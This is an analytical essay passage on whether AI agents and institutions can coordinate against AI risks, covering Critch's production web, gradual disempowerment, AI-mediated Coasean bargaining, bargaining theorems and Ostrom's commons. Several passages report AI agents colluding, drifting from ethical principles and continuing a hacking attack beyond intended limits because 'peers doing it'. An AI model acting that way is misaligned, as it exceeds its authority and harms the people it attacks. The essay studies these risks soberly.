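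*My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* raises climate change as a counterexample. Scientists have given governments clear and detailed warnings for years, and governments still do too little. Shulman had anticipated the comparison. He expected leaders to treat AI more like nuclear war, in which they would die themselves, than like climate change, where action depends more on concern for other people. But the production web resembles climate change for most of its history. It makes people richer at first, each company adds only a little to the danger, and the harm comes late, so honest advisers would have to persuade leaders to treat a slow danger as urgently as a missile attack.

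One commenter questioned whether an honest adviser would know enough to give the warning. In the commenter's version of the accidental war, the AI systems sincerely try to help their governments but are bad at military bargaining. They recommend threats they believe are safe, the leaders agree, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction should also be good at forecasting such a disaster. The commenter was less sure that leaders would notice the weakness, because they might assume that a system that beats people at many tasks also beats them at military bargaining.

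Advisers might also help some people much more than others. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* describes a person with no expertise in AI and little energy for politics who relies on an AI adviser while facing whole government departments and the legal teams of large corporations. Even if every adviser is honest, the people with the most skill and time will get the most out of theirs. Shulman's bargain could save such a person's life but leave them with little say in how governments use AI afterwards. The bargain also might not last. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could probably survive with a few governments controlling a handful of superintelligent systems, but not indefinitely.

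### A little less control each time

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, so it is dangerous to treat an almost aligned system as if it were perfectly aligned. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

The comparison works only if small errors build up without correction. Suppose each decision by an automated chief executive preserves 99.9% of what the board wants. After 100 decisions about 90% is left, and after 1,000 decisions only about 37%. If the board meets the AI after every 100 decisions and fully corrects the drift, the figure never falls below 90%. The meetings therefore matter far more than the small error in each decision, and competition pushes boards to give them up. Christiano would reply that an AI that was really trying to help would notice the drift and correct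 it without waiting for a meeting.

Another commenter suggested that the two men assumed different things about how hard the corrections would be. If a small team could check the AI in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned and the danger comes from competition. But Christiano is right to call it badly misaligned if checking it takes a large fraction of the human effort that went into training it.

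Critch also explained how the loss of control could spread between countries. Suppose two countries both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency becomes influential, but too gradually to alarm either country's leaders. That country's economy pulls ahead, so the other country feels threatened and allows a similar group to grow. By then, the first country's leaders have little power to restrain the original group. The AI systems do what their users want throughout, but the people who gain power have stopped caring whether humanity survives.

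Christiano asked why such a group would win, since people who value human welfare can invest for the future too. He also asked for an example of how American and Chinese manufacturers would cooperate better than their governments do, given that an American company that shared its secrets with Chinese rivals would lose money. Critch replied that highly automated companies would be fast and creative negotiators, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. This is a reason to expect more deals between companies, but it falls well short of showing that the companies would overpower their governments.

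In the same exchange, Critch estimated the chance of a fatal race to the bottom this century at 10% or more. In such a race, two or more cultures would keep giving up control over their technology until humanity died out, without anyone choosing that outcome. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system or power at about 3% at most. He had lowered both estimates substantially over the previous three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss the dangers more openly and governments were putting more pressure on the industry. The estimates are personal judgements with no formal model behind them, but they explain why he wanted more newcomers to work on bargaining between companies and countries, while Christiano and Shulman favoured alignment.

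### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control even if no company's AI turned against its owners. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought to function, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and reasonably content. People can easily overlook this second protection because nobody has ever lived without it.

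In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of the economy. A person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by providing it, and because the customer earns money too. If AI does these jobs more cheaply, people lose their wages and, as Alexander also warned, their importance as customers. Strikes also become less effective when an employer can replace the strikers with software. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would lead employers to turn to AI sooner.

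A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has much less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their work. AI could also supply a growing share of art, argument and companionship, and it would give governments new ways to influence what people believe. People who might have organised against these changes would then find it harder to agree on what was happening.

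People normally use one of these institutions to repair another. For example, voters can elect a government that protects workers, and a public campaign can force a company to change. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such repairs will become harder because the institutions will weaken at the same time. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. They then win rules that let them replace more people, which makes them richer still.

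The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich world because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The earlier saving example shows how the first could lead to the second. People who are ten times richer can buy many more manufactured goods, but the amount of land is fixed. If rivals who are 10,000 times richer want the same land, people can keep only what they already own, and only while the law protects their ownership.

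Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough. An AI that does a job exactly as its employer wishes still takes away the wage someone used to earn for it. Past oppressive governments depended on human labour and tended to collapse when they failed to meet people's basic needs. AI could remove this limit on how badly a government can treat people, as Alexander feared it would for employers.

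### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these gradual scenarios slide towards catastrophe without resisting. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that slows it down, such as political movements that form in response to lost jobs. He traces this to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. The historian Alex Roland preferred to think of technology as opening a door that people can choose not to walk through.

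People's expectations can also change what happens. When customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which can ruin a healthy bank. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of powerful AI could cause a similar upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. The future could then branch, reverse or change suddenly.

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that the growing power of AI companies might prevent this. The charge that they ignore resistance is therefore too strong. But they say much less about when people would start to resist, and the timing could decide the outcome.

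A simple model shows why. Suppose machines do a share *x* of all work, and people's power to resist is 1 − *x*, the share they still do. If their anger grows with the jobs they have already lost, it equals *x*. Successful resistance requires both power and anger, so its strength is *x*(1 − *x*). This is greatest when machines do half the work, and it falls to zero as they take over the rest. If people instead react to the losses they expect, they can be angry while *x* is still close to zero and their power is nearly intact. Jedlička's point about expectations is the most important part of his critique because it gives a reason to think that people might act in time.

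Jedlička also argues that the scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as described. This is true of any detailed prediction, and it is a weak reply to Critch, who argued that the details could change without affecting the ending. To answer him, Jedlička would need to show that resistance usually overcomes competitive pressure. He doesn't try to show this with his historical examples, which he offers mainly as illustrations. Resistance could also add to the danger if it led to violent conflict or if one country slowed down while its rivals did not.

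### Harmful groups of faithful agents

Alexander's lake example shows that perfectly faithful agents can produce a result none of their owners wants. If each fish farmer has an AI that does exactly what the farmer would do, every AI switches off its farm's filter and all the farms lose their profits.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment in general "does not compose". Even if engineers showed that each system was aligned by itself, they would have to show it again for a group of systems, and again for the group's dealings with people and institutions. He cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic. Organisations of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed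 the ethical principles less well. In another, Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private conversations could lead them to pursue conflicting goals, although agents that discussed collusion did not always go through with it.

Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether the group caused the problem or exposed faults the agents already had. The same doubt applies to a real hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack went beyond what people had intended but continued, and one of them wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". The group seems to have influenced this agent, but a fully aligned agent would have stopped.

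Commenting on the argument between Critch and Christiano, Großmann insists that a bad outcome does not prove that an AI was misaligned. If any disaster counts as proof, the claim that aligned AI prevents disasters is true by definition and predicts nothing. Critch had raised this doubt earlier when he replied to Kosoy, asking whether she inferred misalignment from the bad ending or from particular decisions the machines made. Christiano's argument did not depend on the ending, because people could apply his test before any disaster by checking whether the AI tells its owners what it knows and returns their resources when they ask.

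An AI that passes this test might also solve the problem of the lake. The farmers would all want a binding agreement to run their filters, so a faithful and capable AI would try to negotiate one. A commenter on Critch's post asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't do the same. Critch and Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. Faithful agents will therefore do harm as a group when they can't reach or enforce a deal. The view that AI will make agreement easier rests on the hope that AI negotiators will succeed.

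### Is intent-aligned AI enough?

Part of the disagreement comes from defining intent-aligned AI as AI that tries to do what its owner wants. Großmann notes that "what its owner wants" could mean the owner's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Critch's automated chief executive follows the board's instruction to move faster. But Christiano judges it by what the directors want overall, which includes staying alive, and by that standard it is not intent-aligned.

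Suppose engineers meet Christiano's standard, and every AI system warns its owner honestly, never hides its actions and stops when told to. Christiano and Shulman think this would prevent most of the outcomes described above. They expect that boards and governments would hear the warnings, and that the few governments with enough power would force everyone to slow down. Critch expects that many owners would hear the warnings and carry on, because a company that stopped alone would lose its business without saving anyone. Kulveit and colleagues add that by the time the warnings became convincing, voters and governments might have too little power left to act on them. The two sides disagree about whether people with honest, obedient AI could agree to slow down, and enforce the agreement, before competition took away their power to do so.

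## The case that AI will make agreement cheaper

Leaders with the honest AI advisers Shulman imagines would still have to turn the advice into a deal with their rivals. Some optimists think AI can do much of this work too, and that AI agents could cut transaction costs to almost nothing.

### Coase's argument

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a bakery's fan keeps a neighbour awake. Running it at night is worth $60 a week to the baker, and quiet is worth $100 a week to the neighbour. If the law allows the noise, the neighbour can pay the baker $80 a week to switch the fan off, which leaves each of them $20 better off. If the law gives the neighbour a right to quiet, the baker will offer at most $60 for permission and the neighbour will refuse. The fan stays off in both cases, and the law affects only whether the neighbour has to pay for quiet. If running the fan were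 worth $150 to the baker, it would run in both cases.

Now suppose that lawyers, meetings and checks cost $50 a week. The deal creates only $40 of value, so if the law allows the noise, the fan keeps running. An AI agent that did the same work for $1 would make the deal worthwhile again.

### Prices for small harms

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier argues that personal AI agents could make such deals routine. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines an agent that has detailed information about its owner, such as their tolerance for loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, and can bargain with millions of other agents at once.

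In his main example, a delivery truck is about to enter a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent asks a high price for diesel fumes and the neighbours' agents ask lower ones. The truck's agent compares the total with the cost of another route. Suppose the family asks for $3 and 40 other households ask for 10 cents each, which comes to $7. If a detour costs $5, the truck takes it. If roadworks raise the cost of the detour to $12, the truck's agent pays the $7 and the truck drives through. A ban would have kept the truck out even when the detour cost $12, and without any rule it would have driven through even when the detour cost $5. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital, the agents drop their prices to zero.

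Krier concedes that enforcing such a small contract could cost more than the contract is worth. He suggests automatic payments from money set aside in advance, and reputations that follow people who cheat. He accepts that someone must first decide whether residents have a right to clean air or drivers have a right to the road. This choice affects who ends up richer, and it can change the outcome, because a poor household may sell its right to clean air cheaply if it needs cash. He leaves the choice to courts and elections, and proposes public vouchers so that everyone can afford a good agent.

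Bargaining is harder when a deal needs everyone's consent. Krier imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and has to pay every nearby homeowner enough to agree, so any one of them could demand an absurd sum. He proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members will be honest because exaggerating could make the deal fail, and because everyone receives the same payment, so members won't get more by entering a higher figure.

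This reasoning fails for the member with the highest figure. Suppose nine residents would accept $10,000 each and the tenth needs $50,000. If all ten must agree and all receive the same sum, a developer has to pay each of them $50,000, and the tenth resident can raise that by claiming to need $60,000. Even without the false claim, the total is $500,000, although the residents' minimums add up to only $140,000. A developer who would pay up to $300,000 walks away from a deal that could have benefited everyone.

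Krier also proposes that people who keep naming extreme prices should pay a percentage of the price they name. At 2% a year, someone who claims their house is worth $10 million would owe $200,000 a year, compared with $10,000 for a claim of $500,000. Any group that blocked a project would also have to compensate the people harmed by the decision, such as tenants facing higher rents. These charges would make holding out expensive, but a resident who plans to hold out won't volunteer to pay them. A government would therefore have to impose them, or residents would have to accept them before knowing which projects will be proposed.

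### Crowded markets

Other researchers share Krier's view that transaction costs will fall. Obadia (2026), who set out a research programme for the British government agency ARIA, writes that AI is already "collapsing" them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2026), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, examine how this would affect ordinary markets. They expect people to adopt agents first where they already hire help or rely on large platforms, as in housing and job search. An agent doesn't get bored, so it could start negotiating a summer rental 18 months ahead and keep many conversations going at once.

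Agents could also make better markets practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a method of matching people, such as workers and employers, so that no two of them would both prefer each other to the partners they were given. The method works best when everyone ranks all their options, which few people have the patience to do. An agent could produce the ranking from a description of its owner's preferences.

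Cheaper bargaining might help copyright holders who now get no deal at all. In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) count about 280 licensing deals between copyright holders and AI companies by April 2026. Their examples are mostly large organisations such as News Corp, whose agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. A writer whose licence would earn less than a lawyer's fee has little hope of negotiating a deal. Jurcys and Fenwick propose AI agents that bargain for individual creators, but they want the agents supervised because they might misunderstand one another, conflict or collude.

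Communication that takes little effort can also cause coordination failures. Suppose 100 people each send five applications for 100 vacancies, so the average employer receives five. If everyone's agent applies for every job, each employer receives 100 applications, but there are still only 100 jobs. Anyone who sends fewer applications than the others risks missing out on a job. Shahidi and colleagues report that employers are already flooded with applications, and they expect platforms to respond with fees or limits. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents that collect their pages, a fee that works like the toll on Pigou's narrow road.

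Some of the effort that AI saves was useful. Employers could see that an applicant was serious from a letter that took an evening to write, but they lose that signal when a letter takes a second. AI also makes fake identities easier to create, and sellers can respond to shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to even out prices between sellers, although many economists had expected it to. An agent supplied by a platform may also steer its user towards whatever the platform wants to sell. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people will be better off overall.

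### Tools for groups and governments

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched six tools that would help groups coordinate both inside and outside ordinary markets.

| Tool | What it would do | What Forethought thinks is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview the members of a group, find where they agree and suggest next steps | Fairly feasible now |
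| Automated negotiation | Search for a deal between AI delegates that represent each side | Low-stakes trials now, but high-stakes talks need better security |
| Easy arbitration | Read a contract, gather evidence and settle disputes | Basic versions now, but AI is weak at judging conflicting evidence about real events |
| Background networking | Introduce people who could help each other | Within reach, though privacy is a serious problem |
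| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | The core works now, but wider access to records may require new laws |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that someone is keeping a deal without exposing their secrets | Difficult, because the most useful versions must be extremely reliable |

In automated negotiation, each side gives private information to its own AI delegate. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediator, which can use both sides' information to look for terms that suit everyone without revealing it. Each delegate then brings back a proposal and explains how hard it would be to get better terms. Forethought suggests practising on questions such as office temperature. Using delegates to negotiate a treaty would require a level of security that nobody can yet provide. Engineers also don't know how to ensure that a delegate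 serves its owner's long-term interests instead of telling them what they want to hear.

Confidential monitoring would begin once the parties had a deal. They would jointly appoint an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. It would read all of one party's data, request anything that seemed to be missing, and report its conclusions along with how reliable the data seemed. Then it would delete the data. In a more ambitious version, the hardware would prove that the auditor was running the agreed program and could not leak anything.

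Monitoring could help most in assurance games such as the stag hunt, where a hunter had to be more than 75% sure that the other would cooperate. Suppose a company faces the same payoffs and thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is keeping a safety agreement. An auditor clears every honest company and catches 70% of cheats. If it clears the rival, the chance that the rival is honest rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or about 83%, which is high enough for the company to cooperate. If the auditor catches only half of the cheats, the chance rises to exactly 75%, and the company still has no reason to prefer cooperating. The agreement's survival therefore depends on how many cheats the auditor catches, and a determined cheat will feed it forged records to avoid being caught.

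Forethought thinks humanity will need some tools of this kind to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely, but warns that cartels and coup plotters could use them too.

### Promises the powerful can't make

An auditor can reveal that someone has broken a promise, but someone else has to be able to enforce it. Krier's system relies on the state for this. If the delivery company refuses to pay the residents, a court makes it pay, but no court can force the state itself to pay.

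Under the political Coase theorem, which applies Coase's reasoning to governments, people should agree on efficient policies whoever holds power, as long as bargaining costs nothing. The economist Daron Acemoglu objected, in Krier's summary, that those in power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later. Suppose a ruler's private monopoly brings him 10 a year and costs his citizens 30. They could pay him 15 a year to give it up, which would leave him 5 better off and them 15 better off. But if he stays in power, he can take the money and restore the monopoly, and if he gives up power as part of the deal, the citizens can stop paying. A negotiating agent would quickly find the price of 15, but neither side could trust the other to keep the deal.

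*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports this account. Groups reached better outcomes when the rules gave players more ways to commit, even when only some players had these options or when using them required transferring political power. The experimenters could guarantee that commitments held, which real governments find difficult.

Krier replies that open bargaining makes theft more visible and so riskier for a ruler, and that AI could audit public spending and detect corruption. Exposing theft and corruption helps where voters, judges or officials can punish them, but much less in the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, where a government no longer depends on its citizens' work or taxes.

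Rivals can also fail to commit when the balance of power is changing. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year for ten years. State A is stronger now and could secure 60 a year by going to war, even after the war's costs. War would destroy part of the income, so both states could do better with a deal. But next year A will be too weak to secure more than 20 a year by fighting, and from then on B will have no reason to give it more. Even if B hands over the entire 100 this year, A can expect only 280 from peace over the decade (100 plus nine years at 20), compared with 600 from war. If A weakened only slightly, so that it could still secure 58 a year by fighting next year, B could keep the peace by giving A 78 this year, since 78 plus nine years at 58 is 600.

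A sudden shift in power therefore rules out a bargain that would be possible if the shift were slow. Advanced AI might speed up bargaining, but it might also cause a sudden shift if one country's systems pull far ahead in a year or two. In that case, better negotiators would help only if the states could also set up an arrangement that would still bind B once it was stronger, such as joint control of the decisive technology.

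### Secrets that block a deal

Two sides that can trust each other to keep a promise may still fail to agree because each has a reason to hide how much it wants the deal. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that, under broad conditions, no set of bargaining rules can fully overcome this problem.

Their simplest example has a seller with one object and a buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Ideally, the sale would happen whenever the buyer's value *v* is higher than the seller's value *c*. The average gain *v* − *c* would then be 1/6, counting pairs with no sale as zero.

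Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller what an item is worth to them, makes the sale if the buyer's figure is higher, and sets the price halfway between the two. A buyer who values the item at 0.8 and expects an honest seller gains 0.16 on average by telling the truth. By claiming a value of 0.6, the buyer misses some sales but pays less in the others, and the average gain rises to 0.21. Sellers have the same reason to overstate their values.

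The mediator could try to reward honesty. A buyer can always pretend to have a slightly lower value, so the mediator has to leave the buyer enough profit to make pretending pointless. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* calculates that these rewards average 1/6 across all buyers, which is the entire gain from the trade. The seller needs just as much. Honesty on both sides would therefore cost 1/3, so somebody outside the deal would have to pay the missing 1/6, or somebody would have to force the two to take part.

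Without a subsidy or force, the best possible rules allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A buyer with a value of 0.8 offers about 0.62 and a seller with a value of 0.6 asks for 0.65, so they miss a gain of 0.2. Over all possible pairs, the average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile sale happened. Although 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, only about 16% of the gain is lost, because the failed sales are the ones that would have produced the smallest gains.

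The loss can be larger with other distributions of values, but *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the two values are independent, the best feasible rules always secure at least half of the possible gains, and that no rule can guarantee a larger share. Even a 16% loss matters more as the stakes grow, as does the time wasted on Pigou's roads.

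Faster agents do not reduce this loss, because the theorem already assumes that communicating takes no time or effort. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of trading systems, likewise finds that "[i]mpossibility relocates rather than disappears" across several generations of technology.

Three things reduce the problem. The loss per person fades when a market has many buyers and sellers, which helps with delivery trucks but not with superpowers, because there are so few of them. The loss can also disappear when both sides already know that a deal is worthwhile. If the seller's value is between 0 and 1 and the buyer's is between 2 and 3, a fixed price of 1.5 always works. Two countries that both see a threat to their survival may be in this position. Finally, an auditor that could read a company's internal forecasts might find out what a deal is worth to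 it, so bluffing would no longer work. This could make confidential monitoring more valuable than fast negotiation, although an auditor couldn't learn from files how much risk a president would accept in a crisis.

Large groups face a worse problem if everyone has a veto. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that when people's values are private and independent, the chance that they all agree to a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. For example, if each resident is 99% likely to accept a flat payment, ten residents will all accept about 90% of the time, 100 residents about 37% of the time, and 1,000 almost never. Raising the payment to satisfy the most reluctant resident soon makes the project unaffordable, and tailoring it to each person gives people a reason to exaggerate. The theorem shows that no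 cleverer scheme avoids the problem as long as people can refuse.

The contract that saved the lake avoided this problem only because everyone knew that each filter cost $300. If the cost varied from farmer to farmer and each knew only their own, many would claim to need a discount. Krier's example of 10,000 residents forming a coalition "in a nanosecond" leaves out the same problem. Their agents can find each other that fast, but the residents still have a reason to overstate how much pollution harms them. In practice, large groups get around the problem by overriding some members through majority votes or compulsory purchase.

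### Which dangers can people bargain away?

Faster negotiation would help most with dangers that grow while people talk. In the earlier example, invention sped up fourfold while society still took ten years to respond, which left an average of four unresolved dangers at a time. If AI also made the response four times faster, the average would fall back to one. But suppose negotiation takes only six of the ten years, and passing laws and building safeguards takes the other four. Even if AI agents reduced the negotiation time to zero, the response would still take four years, with a new danger arising every two and a half. Society would then face an average of 1.6 dangers at a time, far fewer than four but still more than the one it faced before invention sped up.

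Some dangers involve nobody to bargain with. Krier acknowledges this in the case of someone who wants to release a deadly germ, and he leaves stopping that person to the police. Bargaining can't prevent Bostrom's "easy nukes" or his strangelet accident either.

Bostrom's "worse global warming" resembles the delivery truck case on a global scale. Agents could measure the harm each person does and collect the payments, but each country would still gain by staying out of the scheme while others cut their emissions, and no court could make it join. The "safe first strike" involves only a few governments, all of which would prefer peace. They would need to verify each other's weapons without revealing where their submarines are. Confidential monitoring is meant for this kind of task, but this is also the task that demands the most reliability.

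The company boards in Critch's production web are better placed to reach an agreement. There are few enough of them to negotiate, they would all like to keep their meetings with the AIs that run their companies, and courts could enforce a contract between them. But Critch named competition law as one obstacle. It restricts agreements between rivals however easy they are to draw up, so the boards would need a regulator's permission as well as a good negotiator.

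An agreement among the leading AI developers to slow down would be harder to reach. Each developer keeps its progress secret, a lead of a few months might shift power abruptly, and some of the developers answer to rival governments that no court can bind. AI agents could draft the terms in an afternoon, but the developers would still need a way to check one another's work and a reason to believe that whoever pulled ahead would keep to the deal.

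## The case that institutions will adapt in time

Rival developers would have longer to set up such checks if AI changed society slowly, as some researchers expect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that the benefits and risks come mainly from using AI, not from inventing it, and that organisations can't change how they work as fast as engineers can improve a model.

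### Slow adoption

A new AI method has little effect until companies turn it into products, people choose to use them and organisations rearrange their work around them. Electricity spread this way. Its benefits barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

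Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that earlier versions were safe before putting many cars on the road. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to make business sense. If so, the boards in Critch's production web would keep meeting with the automated chief executive, because a company that stopped checking its AI would lose money.

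Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters will set the pace, not the most careful. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. This is good evidence that AI advice spreads fast, but weaker evidence about control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026) is more worrying for Narayanan and Kapoor because it concerns infrastructure, where their theory predicts the most caution. It warns that AI is becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure faster than operators can safeguard against the risks.

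### Races that regulators stopped

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies race to the bottom, and cite the American steamboat, mining, meatpacking, clothing manufacturing and airline industries as examples. Customers couldn't judge safety, and companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Inspections, liability and labelling ended these races by making the companies bear that cost.

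They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, became the market leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out differently. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. The production web would be closer to social media, because its harm would build up gradually and no single company would cause it.

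Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have less reason than companies to race, because a country that tolerates careless AI suffers most of the resulting accidents itself. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover Bostrom's "safe first strike". They also describe what they consider the median outcome, so their analysis offers little evidence about unlikely disasters.

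### A turn towards reform

The position had shifted by November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to launch a research organisation called STABL. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now call for "dramatic institutional change". The 2025 essay had said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions.

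Kapoor and colleagues criticise two groups. One expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and the other treats today's professions and rules as fixed and tries to make AI fit them. Clinical trials, for example, will delay new medicines however quickly AI designs them. The second group only points out this delay, while Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

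They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, which could greatly speed up progress. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Their case for adaptation doesn't depend on these failures continuing, because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and intend to repeat the tests with newer models.

Their main proposal is societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. In terms of the safety margin, resilience raises the loss society can absorb. The 2025 essay had already recommended early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These measures would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. The essay also favoured releasing open models and spreading power among several regulators, though it acknowledged that these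 steps could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, though it has begun to attract funding. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. Governments have done less. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan call their record "underwhelming" and blame a political system in which too many people can block a decision. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and hospitals to act together, so a society that coordinates badly will also struggle to protect itself from the consequences.

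### Governing without a ruler

Groups can sometimes act together without anyone in charge. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected the best-known evidence in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed residents to graze only as many cows on the shared mountain pasture as they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers used to fight over the best spots, then began to draw lots each September and move one spot along each day. A fisher who arrives at his spot sees at once if someone has taken it, so monitoring takes almost no effort.

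Ostrom found eight features that the lasting arrangements she studied tended to share and the failures mostly lacked. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later reviewed 91 studies and found broad support for her list.

| Ostrom's principle | What it means | Does it hold for advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Partly: few companies lead, but others soon catch up |
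| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the place and the resource | Yes, in industries with their own regulators |
| A say in the rules | Most people bound by the rules can help change them | For developers and strong states, but rarely for others at risk |
| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, check behaviour | Weakly: developers and armed forces guard their secrets |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences | For companies within a country, but hardly between great powers |
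| Cheap dispute settlement | Users can resolve quarrels quickly | For companies, through courts and arbitration |
| Freedom to organise | Governments let users make their own rules | Partly: competition law can restrict deals between companies |
| Layers of organisation | Small groups form part of larger ones | Partly: the international layer has little power over great powers |

Clear boundaries matter because restraint is pointless if newcomers can take whatever the members leave. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best models, so an agreement among today's leaders would have to keep admitting new members, or it would soon cover only part of the danger.

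Monitoring is harder than at Alanya because AI developers don't come across a rival's secret training runs in their everyday work. Inspectors would need access to data centres or a confidential AI auditor, which Forethought considers difficult to build.

Graduated sanctions work when the first offence does limited damage. If one fisher takes another's spot, the other loses a day's catch, so the community can respond mildly and see whether it happens again. A regulator can treat a careless car company the same way, with a warning, then a fine, then the loss of its licence. But a state that breaks an agreement and gains a decisive military lead may never face a second penalty.

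Ostrom's communities also had between 50 and 15,000 members, who depended heavily on the resource they were protecting, but an AI developer can profit from a risk that falls mostly on outsiders. Her evidence refutes the idea that shared problems always need a central ruler, but it supports optimism about AI mainly for companies that answer to regulators and expect to deal with one another for years. Even the fishers at Alanya needed more than a decade of trial and error to work out their rules.

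### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, website operators had only days to respond to several flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit them, so the maintainers left them alone. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a team called Calif used AI in 2026 to build working attacks and warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. An attacker could run programs on a vulnerable server without logging in, and might then steal data or alter the site.

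The researchers and maintainers had to keep the flaws secret until they had a fix, but word leaked. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, before the fix was ready. Some websites went into maintenance mode, which the security company Malwarebytes said might be a precaution (Tsai, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). On 21 October the PHP team released emergency updates for four versions of the language. Many operators spent that day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

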